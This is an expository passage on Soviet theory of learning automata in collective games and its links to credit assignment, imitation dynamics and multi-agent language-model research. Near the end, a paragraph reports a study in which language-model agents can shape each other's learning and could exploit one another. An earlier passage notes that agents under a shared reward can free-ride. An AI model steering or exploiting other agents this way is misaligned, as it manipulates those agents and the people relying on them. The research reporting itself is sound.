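With two sites and a common fund, the loggers are playing a *Goore game*, in which all players have the same chance of reward, which depends only on how many chose each action. Thathachar and Arvind give the example of a muscle lifting a weight. Each of its motor units contributes either a fixed force or none. Too few active units cannot lift the weight and too many waste effort, but it does not matter which ones are active.

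The simplest automata split evenly in this game whatever the payoffs are. Suppose 70 of 100 automata choose action 1, and each automaton is penalised with probability 0.3. On average, 21 switch to action 2 and 9 switch to action 1, so the numbers move towards 50 each. A different penalty probability would change only how fast this happens.

Deeper automata can do better because they stay longer in a split that brings more rewards. If they move rarely enough to do so one at a time, the earlier method of counting crossings shows how much better. Let s_m be the share of trials on which m of the N players choose action 1, and T(m) the average length of a visit at the penalty probability for that split. Moves from m to m+1 must be as frequent as moves back:

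s_m (N − m)/T(m) = s_(m+1) (m + 1)/T(m+1).

So s_m is proportional to C(N, m) × T(m), where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m players out of N. C(N, m) is highest for an even split, whereas T(m) is highest for the split with the fewest penalties. The memory depth n affects only T(m), which grows roughly as ((1 − p)/p)^n if the penalty probability p is below one half.

Suppose ten players have a penalty probability of 0.2 when two of them choose action 1, and the probability rises by 0.04 for each player above or below that number. An even split then has a penalty probability of 0.32. There are 252 ways to split evenly and only 45 ways to reach the best split, with two players on action 1. But at depth 10, an average visit to the best split lasts 1.7 million trials, compared with 5,200 for the even split. The group spends about 70 per cent of its time at the best split and about 1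 per cent at the even one, and each player is rewarded on 78.5 per cent of trials, close to the maximum of 80 per cent.

The average gain falls as players join, even if the rewards depend in the same way on the share of players choosing each action. With 20 players of depth 10, the reward rate is 76 per cent. With 100, it is about 70 per cent, and about 46 players choose the action that only 20 should. The number of nearly even arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the group, while the advantage in visit length at a given depth stays the same. The hundred automata would need a depth of about 55 for 20 to be the most common number choosing that action. An average visit would then last about 2 × 10^33 trials, which at a billion trials a second would take millions of times the age of the universe.

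Varshavsky and Pospelov conclude from these long visits that reaching the best arrangement may lose more than the arrangement gains. They compare it to a routine that raises a computer's capacity by 5 per cent but takes two hours a day to run. They put the net loss at 3 per cent, though it is nearer 4. They consider a common fund useful for small groups but beyond human limits for a whole workshop, which is one reason to pool gains only among neighbours.

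Each automaton must also receive its own random draw. If a single draw rewarded or penalised all of them at once, two linear tactic automata that reached the same state would make the same moves forever, and the group could no longer divide.

### The proofs and the game's later use

In 1965, Volkonskii applied his approximation for automata with deep memories to a Goore game from a paper that V. A. Borovikov and V. I. Bryzgalov published that year. Thathachar and Arvind, however, credit Tsetlin with formulating the game. Boris Pittel also analysed a version of it in 1965.

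Sushkov (1973), in *Symmetric Games for Large Aggregates of Probabilistic Automata*, proved that approximate equations for symmetric systems of this kind become exact as the number of automata grows without limit. Averaging a Goore game over a very large group predicts an even split at any fixed depth, because all the automata leave their current action at the same rate. Varshavsky and Pospelov cite this prediction as a warning against analysing averages, since deep automata do find the best split. That finding is compatible with Sushkov's proof because the outcome depends on whether the memory or the group grows faster, and a depth of 10 counts as deep for ten players but not for a hundred.

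Gurvich (1975), in *Method for asymptotic investigation of games between automata*, reported disproving a "slowness hypothesis" from the early theory and solving allocation games and common-fund games. The formula for s_m depends on the automata moving rarely, so it is most reliable for deep automata in small groups.

The American computer scientists Tung and Kleinrock (1996) turned the game into an engineering method in *Using finite state automata to produce self-optimization and self-control*. They gave each agent in a distributed system an automaton and used the shared reward to coordinate the agents. They also provided a general way to analyse such systems, which earlier work had analysed only in special cases. The method is attractive to engineers because a controller only has to observe the group's overall performance and broadcast one signal to all the agents.

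Automata that keep adjustable probabilities instead of states also have trouble with large groups. Thathachar and Arvind used learners that respond only to rewards, in a game whose payoff peaks when 30 per cent of players choose the first action. For each group size, they picked the largest step size that produced no wrong result in 20 runs. Groups of 4 players took an average of 84 trials to settle, groups of 8 took 12,025, and groups of 16 took 61,279. Most of the increase comes from the smaller steps that larger groups needed.

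Thathachar and Arvind then gave each player 32 automata that shared one set of probabilities and played 32 games at once. This cut the 16 players' time to 1,713 rounds. Those rounds still add up to almost 55,000 plays, so the method saves time but hardly reduces the number of plays needed.

They also showed that, in the limit of small steps, the stable resting points of their learners in the Goore game are exactly the Nash points. Less is known about games with a common payoff in general. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), convergence proofs for learning automata cover only small numbers of players and actions. Granmo (2018), who introduced the Tsetlin machine, calls the vanishing signal-to-noise ratio a "longstanding problem" of automata teams and designed a new game to avoid it.

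### A question about capitalism and socialism

Someone at an international conference asked Varshavsky and Pospelov whether their results meant that capitalism is more profitable with a simple management system and socialism with an elaborate one. They replied in their book that the question was "not utterly senseless". They wrote that socialism needs efficient management to realise all its advantages, and that this was why Lenin stressed accounting and why the Communist Party had always worked to improve management.

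A Soviet publisher could print that answer in 1984, but it does not follow from the model. The threshold concerns the players' memory, and the game's only management is a rule for dividing money. Better administration would not help shallow automata unless it could tell each one how much its own action had added to the total, and paying each one by that amount would mean giving up the common fund.

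The model shows how equal shares hide the effect of a player's own actions, and how this gets worse as more players share. That applies to a bonus scheme in a capitalist company as much as to one in a Soviet plant. But the model has no ownership, prices or investment. Its automata also cannot work less hard, so it leaves out the usual objection to equal pay, that people will shirk. Private incomes are not always better in the model, either. They cost the group 40 roubles a month in the swindlers' game, and the loggers do better with a fund even at depth 1.

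### Paying each agent for its own contribution

The instrument reader's difficulty is an example of the *credit assignment* problem, the problem of working out how much each action, or each member of a group, contributed to an outcome. Wolpert and Tumer discuss this problem for groups of learning programs in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. They call a group in which every agent receives the whole group's reward a *team game*, and write that an agent in a large team has trouble discerning "the echo of its behavior" in the common result.

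They want an agent's reward to be *factored*, meaning that a change in the agent's action raises its reward exactly when it raises the group's. They also want it to be *learnable*, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own actions compared with everybody else's. A shared reward is always factored, but an agent in a large group has difficulty learning from it. A swindler can learn more easily from his own income, but that income is not factored, because he gains 10 roubles by entering the rich district while the group loses 40.

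A *difference reward*, which Wolpert and Tumer call the Wonderful Life Utility, meets both requirements. It is

D_i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by a fixed one).

The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes D_i by exactly as much as it changes G. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

For the swindlers, the fixed action can be staying at home. A player who shares a district has a difference reward of 0, because the district would yield the same total without him. If he is alone in a poor district, his difference reward is 40 roubles. Moving from a shared rich district to an empty poor one therefore raises his reward by 40 roubles, compared with 4 under the common fund, and he needs about 200 trials to detect the increase instead of 19,000.

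Even a linear tactic automaton can use such a signal. At depth 10, its average visit to a shared district lasts only 20 trials, far less than a visit to a district it has to itself. Crowding therefore ends soon, and the group stays near its maximum of 460. But the signal requires somebody to know what the group would have earned without each player.

Wolpert and Tumer tested such rewards on 60 agents that chose which nights of the week to visit a bar. In the version where each agent picks one night, a night with y visitors adds y e^(−y/3) to the group's reward. This amount is largest when three agents come. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. It gives a total reward of 6.6, compared with 3.4 for an even spread.

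The researchers varied the number of nights each agent attended from one to six and averaged 20 runs for each number. The shared reward performed poorly for every number of nights, although it was factored. A difference reward that replaced the agent's action with an average one performed well throughout, but a version that replaced it with attending every night did badly when agents attended only one or two nights.

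Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any algorithm that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With local rewards, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by about 100 and the second by about 3. The exponential waits in the Goore game are therefore a weakness of Tsetlin's design, but a better learner could still need more examples as the team grows.

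A Goore game is a team game with a yes-or-no reward and nothing else to observe, so it is an exact case of the credit assignment problem. Wolpert and Tumer's argument that difference rewards are factored applies to it unchanged. But the Soviet circle's remedies were deeper memory, smaller groups, and taxes on private incomes, none of which measures each player's contribution.

### Teams of language models

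Developers now train groups of language-model agents to work on a task together, often using a single score for the finished result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that give every agent this same score, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding. Under these methods, an agent that did nothing useful in a successful run gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem. The survey describes *Shapley values* as the most principled alternative. An agent's Shapley value is what it adds to the team's result, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could have joined.

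*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews other ways to assign credit to individual agents. One compares results across teams with different members. In another, a language model reads the agents' whole conversation and assesses what each contributed. In a third, a language model writes a short program that calculates the credit.

*COSAC* (2026) compares giving each agent individual credit with a shared-reward method, MA-GRPO. Four copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, teams with individual credit reached a final reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for teams with a shared reward. When it depended on each agent being correct, the shared-reward teams finished slightly higher on average, though the error ranges overlapped. The experiment used only ten questions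 and four small agents, so it is modest evidence that individual credit helps most where one agent's success depends on the others. The results also show that a team of four can learn a good deal from a shared reward.

In both the old and new work, each agent learns little from a shared reward about its own part in the result. But a language model has no memory depth in Tsetlin's sense, so neither the threshold nor the formula for s_m applies to it. A team of language models also leaves a written record, unlike the automata. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this record to calculate credit by going back to a message, substituting another one the agent could have sent, and running the team again from that point. Earlier researchers usually had to estimate the alternative outcome, because repeating a decision in a physical environment means restoring the environment to its earlier state.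 The same problem arises if an agent has changed something outside the record, for example by sending an email or editing a live website.

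## Local exchange, imitation and reasoning about others

Taxes, difference rewards and a common fund all need a central body that can observe or pay the whole group. Varshavsky and Pospelov also looked for remedies that work without one, in which each automaton exchanges a little information or income with one or two others.

The simplest contact they considered is *random pair interaction*. Varshavsky, Marakhovsky and Peschansky define it for an even number of identical automata in *Synchronization of Interacting Automata*, a paper submitted in June 1969. On every trial, all the automata pair off at random, regardless of earlier pairings, and each one's next state depends on its own state and its partner's. The researchers used these interactions to synchronize a group. One automaton gets a starting signal, the signal spreads from pair to pair, and some trials later nearly all the automata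 enter the same final state on the same step. In one of their two designs, the memory each automaton needs does not grow with the size of the group. They calculated the group's behaviour using only the average share of automata in each state, and simulations of 1,024 automata agreed with the calculation.

### Swapping places

Swapping districts at random meetings can equalise the swindlers' average incomes without a common fund. Suppose one swindler starts in the rich district and the other nine in separate poor ones, and any two who meet exchange districts. A swap never changes the number of men in a district, so the total stays at its maximum of 460 roubles. If every pair is equally likely to meet, each man spends a tenth of his time in the rich district and averages 46 roubles.

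Automata that swap places while they learn also have the fund's main drawback. An automaton that keeps its depth when it swaps collects penalties from every site in turn, so its penalties reflect the group's average more than its own choices. According to Varshavsky and Pospelov, deeper memory brings such a group towards the maximum-value point, but just as slowly as with the fund.

They also write that, at any memory depth, swapping earns the group at least as much as private incomes or a common fund would. The loggers are a counterexample, because swapping leaves automata of depth 1 at the Antos point, where the hundred loggers average 300 roubles, while a common fund would give them 305.

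### Copying a partner

The second rule applies only when an automaton is about to change its action. It then takes its partner's action, so if the partner is doing the same thing, it keeps its current action. Varshavsky and Pospelov compare the automaton to a disappointed holiday-maker who asks friends where they went last summer.

Take a large group of depth-1 automata, with shares x and y at two sites whose penalty probabilities are p_1 and p_2. On each trial, a share x p_1 of the group gets a penalty at site 1. Only those with a partner at site 2 can leave, and they make up a share y of the unlucky ones. The flow from site 1 to site 2 is therefore x y p_1, and the flow back is x y p_2. If both sites are occupied, the flows balance only when

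p_1 = p_2.

When the penalty probabilities at the two sites are equal, players do equally well at either, so in a large group nobody gains by moving and the balance is a Nash equilibrium. Without copying, the flows of players out of the two sites are x p_1 and y p_2, so at equal penalty probabilities the more crowded site loses more players because it has more of them. Copying removes this effect because the more crowded site also has more players for others to copy.

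For the loggers, the condition is 0.25x² = 0.15 + 0.05y, so x = 0.8. The simplest automata thus reach the split that isolated automata approach only with unlimited memory. They also settle sooner than deep automata and respond faster when the environment changes. As with deeper memory, reaching the Nash point lowers the loggers' average, here from 300 roubles to 272, but raises the average in the game where site 1 always pays 300.

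In the Goore game, all players have the same penalty probability, so copying makes the two flows equal at every split and removes the tendency towards an even split. Varshavsky and Pospelov report that copiers of depth n earn as much as isolated automata of depth 2n and converge as fast as isolated automata of depth n. They do not mention that chance still changes the number of automata on each action, and that once all of them have the same action, there is no other action left to copy. Suppose two of ten depth-1 automata start on action 1. The expected number on action 1 stays at two forever, so the group ends up entirely on action 2 with probability 0.8 and entirely on action 1 with probability 0.2. Deeper memory makes the good splits last longer, but the group still ends up on a single action.

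### The replicator equation

The same count works for any number of actions. If p̄ is the group's average penalty probability, the share x_i of players on action i changes on each trial by an average of

x_i (p̄ − p_i).

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through populations. One of its central equations, the *replicator equation*, has the same form. The share x_i of a strategy with payoff F_i changes at the rate x_i (F_i − F̄), where F̄ is the average payoff. If the payoff is the probability of a reward, then F_i = 1 − p_i and the two expressions are identical.

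The rules behind them match as well. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists three kinds of imitation that lead to the replicator equation. In one, "imitation driven by dissatisfaction", a player using strategy i switches to strategy j at the rate x_j (K − F_i), where K is a constant. With K = 1, this becomes x_j p_i, the Soviet copying rule for automata of depth 1.

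This is an exact match, but only for averages. The automata move in steps, while the replicator equation describes continuous time, and a small group varies around the average. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) proves that the equation describes an infinitely large population under a related rule, in which players compare their latest payoffs and copy only those who did better.

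*Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) attributes the equation to Taylor and Jonker, who published it in 1978, and cites Helbing's 1992 work for a derivation from pairwise imitation. The Russian edition of *Puppets Without Strings* came out between the two, in 1984, so the Soviet authors should not be credited with the equation itself. The book gives the copying rule and the result but leaves out the calculation, and readers are asked to believe the result.

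Because the match is exact, theorems about the equation also apply to the average behaviour of large groups of copying automata. Mertikopoulos and Viossat review a proof that such imitation always eliminates a strategy that does worse than another in every situation. In the public goods game, copying would therefore cut the contribution rate of depth-1 automata from 41 per cent to zero. A strategy missing at the start also never appears, as with hitchhiking traits. If all hundred loggers begin at site 2, they stay there, earning 240 roubles each, although the first man to try site 1 would earn almost 400.

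Engineers value the rule because it needs little information. *Anchored Network Users* (2017) considers imitation for devices that choose among radio networks, and points out that a device need not know how many others use each network, since meeting one of them at random has the same effect. Computer scientists have also returned to random pairs. In *Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model*, Alistarh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) study agents that meet in this way and update their strategies by a fixed local rule. Each agent plays against the partner it meets, whereas a logger's pay depends on everyone at his site, so the results do not carry over directly to the loggers.

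### Sharing with the neighbours

Many man-made networks have fixed connections. Varshavsky and Pospelov mention water stations along a pipeline, where each station sells the water it draws but lowers the pressure for the stations next to it. In their numerical example, players in a ring each choose A or B. A player gains 10 if its choice matches only its left neighbour's, gains 2 if it matches only its right neighbour's, gains nothing if it matches neither, and loses 2 if it matches both.

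In the arrangement ABAB…, nobody matches anybody and everyone gains 0. A player who switched would match both neighbours and get −2, so this is a Nash point. In AABB…, half the players gain 10 and half gain 2, for an average of 6, the highest possible. But a player with 2 can switch and get 10. The switch lowers the left neighbour's gain by 12 and the right neighbour's by 10, so the group's total gain falls by 14.

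Now suppose every player divides its gain equally among itself and its two neighbours. The table shows how a single switch affects the player who makes it.

| Arrangement and player | Own gain, before and after | Share of the neighbourhood fund, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AABB…, player gaining 2 | 2 → 10 | 7⅓ → 2⅔ |
| AABB…, player gaining 10 | 10 → 2 | 4⅔ → 0 |
| ABAB…, any player | 0 → −2 | 0 → 3⅓ |

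With the neighbourhood fund, AABB… becomes stable and ABAB… stops being stable. A player's switch changes only three gains, and the player receives a third of each, so its share changes by a third of the change in the group's total. In a ring of 100 players, the switch that reduces the group's total by 14 lowers the switcher's share by 4⅔. With a common fund for the whole ring, the share would fall by only 0.14, which is much harder to detect.

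This reward is therefore factored in Wolpert and Tumer's sense. Any single switch also changes it in proportion to the change in their difference reward, so this parallel with modern credit assignment is exact too. The parallel depends on players affecting only their neighbours. A logger affects every man at his site, so he would have to share with all of them.

A neighbourhood fund, like a fund for the whole group, can also stabilise worse arrangements. For example, no player in AAABBB… gains by switching alone, although the average payoff is only 3⅓.

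### Pumps that switch together

Instead of changing incomes, one can let automata predict each other. Varshavsky and Pospelov imagine a ring of village gardens, each with a pump that feeds a shared channel. Two pumps can water three adjacent gardens, so the village trust wants only every second pump to run, to save power. It imposes fines at random, and the probability that a pump brings a fine is the share of its two neighbours that are in the same state as it, on or off. A running pump therefore always brings a fine if both neighbours are running and never if both are idle. After a fine, the automaton that controls the pump turns it on if it was off, or off if it was on.

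If all the pumps start on, every automaton gets a fine and switches off. Each then gets a fine for being off and switches on again, and the cycle never ends. Varshavsky and Pospelov say that the ring has no equilibrium point, but their own table gives no fines when every other pump is on, so a ring that reaches this alternating pattern keeps it. If a ring of four pumps starts with three on and one off, it is as likely to solve the problem by reaching the alternating pattern as to end up switching on and off forever. The next trial produces the alternating pattern with probability 1/4, switches all the pumps off with probability 1/4, and otherwise leaves one pump out of step with the other three.

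The automata in this cycle respond only to their own fines, behaviour that Varshavsky and Pospelov call level 0 of reflexion. A level-1 automaton predicts what its neighbours will do next if they are at level 0, then chooses the state with the lower expected fine. A level-2 automaton treats its neighbours as level 1, and so on. Each higher level uses the states of more pumps, with two on either side for level 1 and three for level 2.

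Suppose five neighbouring pumps are on, off, on, on and off, and the middle one has a level-1 automaton. Its left neighbour stands between two running pumps, so it will get no fine and will stay off. Its right neighbour has a 0.5 probability of a fine and may switch off. If the middle pump stays on, its expected probability of a fine is 0.25. If it switches off, the probability is 0.75, so it stays on.

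Giving all the automata the same extra level of reasoning does not help. If all the pumps are on and all the automata are at level 1, each predicts that its neighbours will switch off, so each stays on. All of them are wrong, and they repeat the mistake on every trial. At level 2, each expects its neighbours to stay on and therefore switches off, and the whole ring switches on and off together, as it did at level 0.

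If level-0 and level-1 automata alternate around the ring, they solve the problem in one trial. The level-0 automata switch off, the level-1 automata correctly predict this and stay on, and there are no more fines. In Varshavsky and Pospelov's simulations, only certain mixtures of levels reached the alternating on-off pattern, though the levels themselves did not have to alternate strictly.

They conclude that mixed groups perform better than uniform ones when control is decentralised. They found the same in a simulation of herdsmen choosing pastures with incomplete information, where the most stable groups were about 40 per cent neutral, 40 per cent moderately pessimistic and 20 per cent moderately optimistic. In *Games of Automata Possessing Different Activities*, Butrimenko (1967) made automata differ in their probability of taking part in the game.

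A coin toss can break the cycle as surely as a difference in reasoning can, so the pumps do not need different kinds of automata. The cycle occurs because identical automata respond in the same way at the same moment. Suppose that all of them are at level 0 and each tosses a coin after a fine, switching only on heads. This is the stay-put version of Krylov's automaton at depth 1. A uniform ring now breaks up by chance. If the number of pumps is even, the alternating pattern is the only one the automata cannot leave, so they eventually reach it.

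### Groups of similar language models

Agents that run on the same language model are less alike than the pumps. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's output, and each agent may build up its own history. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) studies agents that can talk to each other and must decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. It cites work in which identical agents developed distinct personalities through interaction.

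In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a version without communication, in which agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited resource. With four agents and two units, agents based on larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for agents based on smaller models. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25 per cent. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap between larger and smaller models.

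Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike end up acting together, as the pumps do. Their data support this only in part. In groups of three with one unit to share, "optimist" agents overloaded the system on 89 per cent of rounds, yet their sequences of actions were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each made a request 80 per cent of the time would overload it about as often, so the optimists seem to have shared a tendency to ask too often. The blinking pumps each run exactly half the time, as the trust wishes, but they all run at once. Random switching fixes that problem, but agents that all ask too often must also learn to ask less.

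*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to the copying rule. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played 20 rounds of six games, and the experimenters varied how many other agents' past actions each agent could see. In five games, agents tended to move towards the actions they observed, and in the sixth, a congestion game, they moved away from them. Seeing more agents' actions helped or made little difference in games where the attractive choice also served the group. It tended to lower the group's total payoff in the congestion game and in two public goods games, one of which went best when agents could not see each other's actions.

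Copying likewise helps automata in some games, hurts them in others, and ends contributions to a public good. But the replicator equation does not predict the size of the effect in the language models, which follow no fixed copying rule. Ilami and Heydari also tested only one model. Akimov and Soutchanski had asked a similar question about automata in *Automata Simulation of N-Person Social Dilemma Games*. They gave their automata more information than Tsetlin's had and studied how this affected the emergence of cooperation.

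Ilami and Heydari found that the arrangement of links also mattered. Among networks with the same number of links, two tight clusters joined by a bridge did worst in the congestion and public goods games, at 13 to 33 per cent below the best network. They favour the explanation that bad habits become established inside each cluster. These links only showed agents what others did, whereas local contact in the ring game helped players by changing what they earned.

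Levels of reflexion more loosely resemble *opponent shaping*, in which an agent anticipates how another one learns and chooses its actions to steer that learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), presented as the first study of this with language models, reports that they can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. According to the paper, an agent could use this influence to steer others towards cooperation or to exploit them. A level-1 pump only predicts its neighbours' next move and adapts to it. Yet an automaton in the ring can steer the others without predicting anything. If one pump in an even ring of level-0 automata never switches off, whatever the fines, the rest eventually settle into the alternating pattern around it.

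## How the work spread and whether alignment research drew on it

Tsetlin died in 1966, in his early forties. A collection of his papers on automata and biological systems came out in Moscow in 1969. The English edition of 1973 was titled *Automaton Theory and Modeling of Biological Systems*, according to Kirtchik. Varshavsky's monograph on the collective behaviour of automata appeared in Russian, also in 1973.

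Western specialists could read a good deal of the work before then. The journal that printed several of the papers on groups of automata had an English edition, *Problems of Information Transmission*, whose first volume contains Ginzburg and Tsetlin's 1965 simulations. Varshavsky wrote chapters for the British series *Machine Intelligence* in 1968, 1969 and 1972. Stefanuk brought the subject to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, with *Collective Behaviour of Automata and the Problems of Stable Local Control* (1971).

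### Radio stations, queues and telephones

The best-documented Soviet application is radio. In *Power Regulation in a Group of Radio Stations*, Stefanyuk (also spelled Stefanuk) and Tsetlin (1967) studied stations that interfere with one another. A station that raises its power strengthens its own signal but adds noise for the others. Stefanyuk and Tsetlin showed that some combinations of noise-to-signal ratios are impossible for a group, whatever power its stations use.

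Suppose there are two stations, and each one's listeners also receive the other station at a fifth of its power, plus one unit of background noise. If both stations want a signal γ times as strong as everything else, each needs a power of

p = γ(0.2p + 1), so p = γ/(1 − 0.2γ).

For γ = 4 this gives 20 units, and at γ = 5 no power is high enough. Suppose both stations start from zero and repeatedly set their power to what the current interference requires. With a target of γ = 4, their power goes from 4 to 7.2 to 9.8 and levels off at 20. With a target of γ = 6, it goes from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8 and keeps growing, even though each station uses only the power it needs to be heard at that moment.

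Stefanyuk continued this work after Tsetlin's death. In *Some Local Stability Criteria of Power Regulation* (1968), he looked for rules that keep each station's choice of power stable when it has only local information. In *Local Criteria for Stable Choice of Power Level* (1969), he started from the fact that the natural criterion for a single channel no longer works in a group. In *"Mutual Assistance" in an Aggregate of Radio Stations* (1971), he let stations spend part of their power on relaying one another's signals and worked out when this is worthwhile.

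The other applications are less well documented. Ginzburg and Tsetlin's automata allocated a computer's resources only in simulation and in a simple case. Narendra and Thathachar list further Soviet attempts, on switching circuits, signal detection and setting priorities in queues. Varshavsky and Pospelov like to use telephone networks as an example, but they describe how companies in the existing world network coordinated by paying each other to carry traffic, not how automata routed calls. The clearest routing project in Narendra and Thathachar's survey is Canadian. In 1974 Narendra and two colleagues applied learning automata to traffic in a large telephone network in British Columbia.

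Varshavsky and Pospelov write that automata models were the most widely used in practical control. But ten years earlier, Narendra and Thathachar wrote that applications lagged behind the theory and that researchers had reported only a few attempts at them.

### How the field got its name

Narendra and Thathachar named the field in 1974. They credit Tsetlin with the idea of using automata in random environments as models of learning, but reserve the term "learning automaton" for machines that adjust the probabilities of their actions. Tsetlin's machines become a special case, in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. The move to adjustable probabilities had a practical motive, since Varshavsky and Vorontsova had observed that it let a machine work with fewer states. K. S. Fu and his associates at Purdue University were among the first to bring such machines into Western control engineering,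 from 1965.

The survey's bibliography shows how much Soviet work had reached the West. Soviet authors wrote 14 of the 15 works it lists on deterministic automata, and the other is Japanese. The bibliography includes Tsetlin's first article, from 1961, but not the 1973 English collection.

Narendra and Thathachar wanted to use learning automata for engineering tasks such as finding the best settings for a controller. The usual methods moved step by step towards better settings and could get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the result worse. An automaton can try any setting at any time. But a controller with five dials of ten positions each has 100,000 settings, and a single automaton would need a probability for every one. Five automata with a common reward, one for each dial, need only 50 probabilities in total. The proof that such a team finds the best setting covered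 only problems with a single peak, so the team had no guarantee on problems with several peaks, where a single automaton had an advantage over the usual methods.

Kaelbling and colleagues gave learning automata one short subsection in their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning. They included a diagram of Tsetlin's linear tactic automaton and explained that researchers moved to probabilities because it is "inconvenient to describe algorithms as finite-state automata". For the subject as a whole, they referred readers to Narendra and Thathachar, not to any Soviet paper.

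The survey also says that the automaton solves a two-armed bandit "arbitrarily near optimally" as the number of states grows. It omits Tsetlin's condition that the best action must succeed at least half the time. A reader relying only on this survey would therefore expect the automaton to approach the minimum even in the (0.9, 0.6) maze, where it cannot.

### The Tsetlin machine

In 2018 Ole-Christoffer Granmo, of the University of Agder in Norway, went back to Tsetlin's original design. His paper *The Tsetlin Machine* describes a method that uses teams of two-action automata to form logical rules for classifying data.

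A lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end may be wired to light when exactly one switch is up. Two rules describe when it is lit: "the first switch is up and the second is not" and "the second switch is up and the first is not". Granmo calls such a rule, a list of conditions that must all hold, a *clause*. Each switch can be up or not up, which gives four possible conditions, and each clause has one automaton per condition that determines whether the clause includes it. The two clauses therefore need eight automata. In the full design, half of the clauses vote for an answer and half vote against it, and the machine gives that answer unless the votes against outnumber the votes for.

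The automata learn from examples. For a clause that votes for "lit", the feedback works as follows.

| Example | Effect on the clause's automata |
|---|---|
| Lamp lit, clause holds | Conditions that are true in the example are pushed towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and false ones towards exclusion with probability 1/s |
| Lamp lit, clause fails | All conditions are pushed towards exclusion with probability 1/s |
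| Lamp off, clause holds | Excluded conditions that are false in the example are pushed towards inclusion |
| Lamp off, clause fails | None |

The designer chooses the number s, and a larger s produces longer, more specific clauses. In the third case, the clause is wrong, and including one false condition stops it from holding. An automaton can also receive no signal, an option Tsetlin's automata did not have.

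A second number, T, stops all the clauses from learning the same pattern. If the clauses' votes on a lit example add up to v, between −T and T, each clause that votes for "lit" gets feedback with probability (T − v)/2T. With T = 10, the probability is 30 per cent at v = 4 and zero at v = 10, so the remaining clauses are free to learn other patterns.

Granmo addresses the weak signal in large teams, which Tung and Kleinrock had explored in 1996, by making each automaton's feedback depend on its own condition and its own clause. This is closer to a local reward than to a common fund. On five benchmarks, including handwritten digit recognition, the machine's accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods such as decision trees and simple neural networks. Later versions process images, predict numerical values and analyse medical texts.

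### What has been proved about it

Granmo states that the Nash points of this game correspond to the most accurate logical formulas. He argues that the machine finds such a formula with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but the later proofs, which he co-wrote, cover much less than that.

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, analysed what is in effect the staircase lamp, using two clauses and eight automata of depth 1, which have 256 joint states. For T = 1 and s = 10, they calculated that the machine reaches one of two states with probability 1 and stays there. The two states differ only in which clause contains which rule. In either state, exactly one clause is true on every lit example, so the votes add up to T and feedback stops. Unlit examples also produce no feedback, because both clauses are false on them. The result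 assumes unlimited training and examples without errors.

Belaid, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines* that researchers had proved convergence for one and two input bits but not for the general case. The general case is difficult because the feedback on one condition depends on which others the clause includes. Belaid and colleagues therefore studied a simplified machine in which each condition gets its feedback independently. They report that a single clause converges with probability 1 to any target rule if a parameter p is between 0.5 and 1.

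Their argument establishes asymptotic optimality, which is weaker than certain convergence, because it shows only that each automaton is more likely to be pushed towards the right choice than away from it. If the rule has two conditions, p is 0.75 and all inputs are equally common, an automaton for a correct condition is pushed towards including it on 62.5 per cent of examples and away from it on the rest. At depth 10, it will still leave the condition out about 0.6 per cent of the time, however long training lasts. For a rule with ten conditions, the share of examples that push it towards inclusion falls to 50.05 per cent, and each automaton needs a depth of about 2,350 to be right 99 per cent of the time.

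The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and the Tsetlin machine is a small, specialised branch of machine learning. Research on learning automata also continues, including the 2026 work on hierarchies without a shared signal. In Moscow, Stefanuk put the linear tactic automaton in an environment described by fuzzy sets instead of probabilities and found results closely analogous to Tsetlin's (*Behavior of finite automata in fuzzy environment*, 2014).

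### The evidence of influence

Narendra and Thathachar cite Tsetlin, Kaelbling and colleagues cite Narendra and Thathachar, and Granmo cites Tsetlin as well as Tung and Kleinrock. No similar chain of citations leading to alignment research has been found, but this does not rule out influence. Showing that the main alignment papers and surveys do not cite the Soviet work would require searching their reference lists, and even then its ideas could have reached alignment researchers through textbooks. At least some alignment research has other origins. The work on trait hitchhiking, for example, starts from the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary theory.

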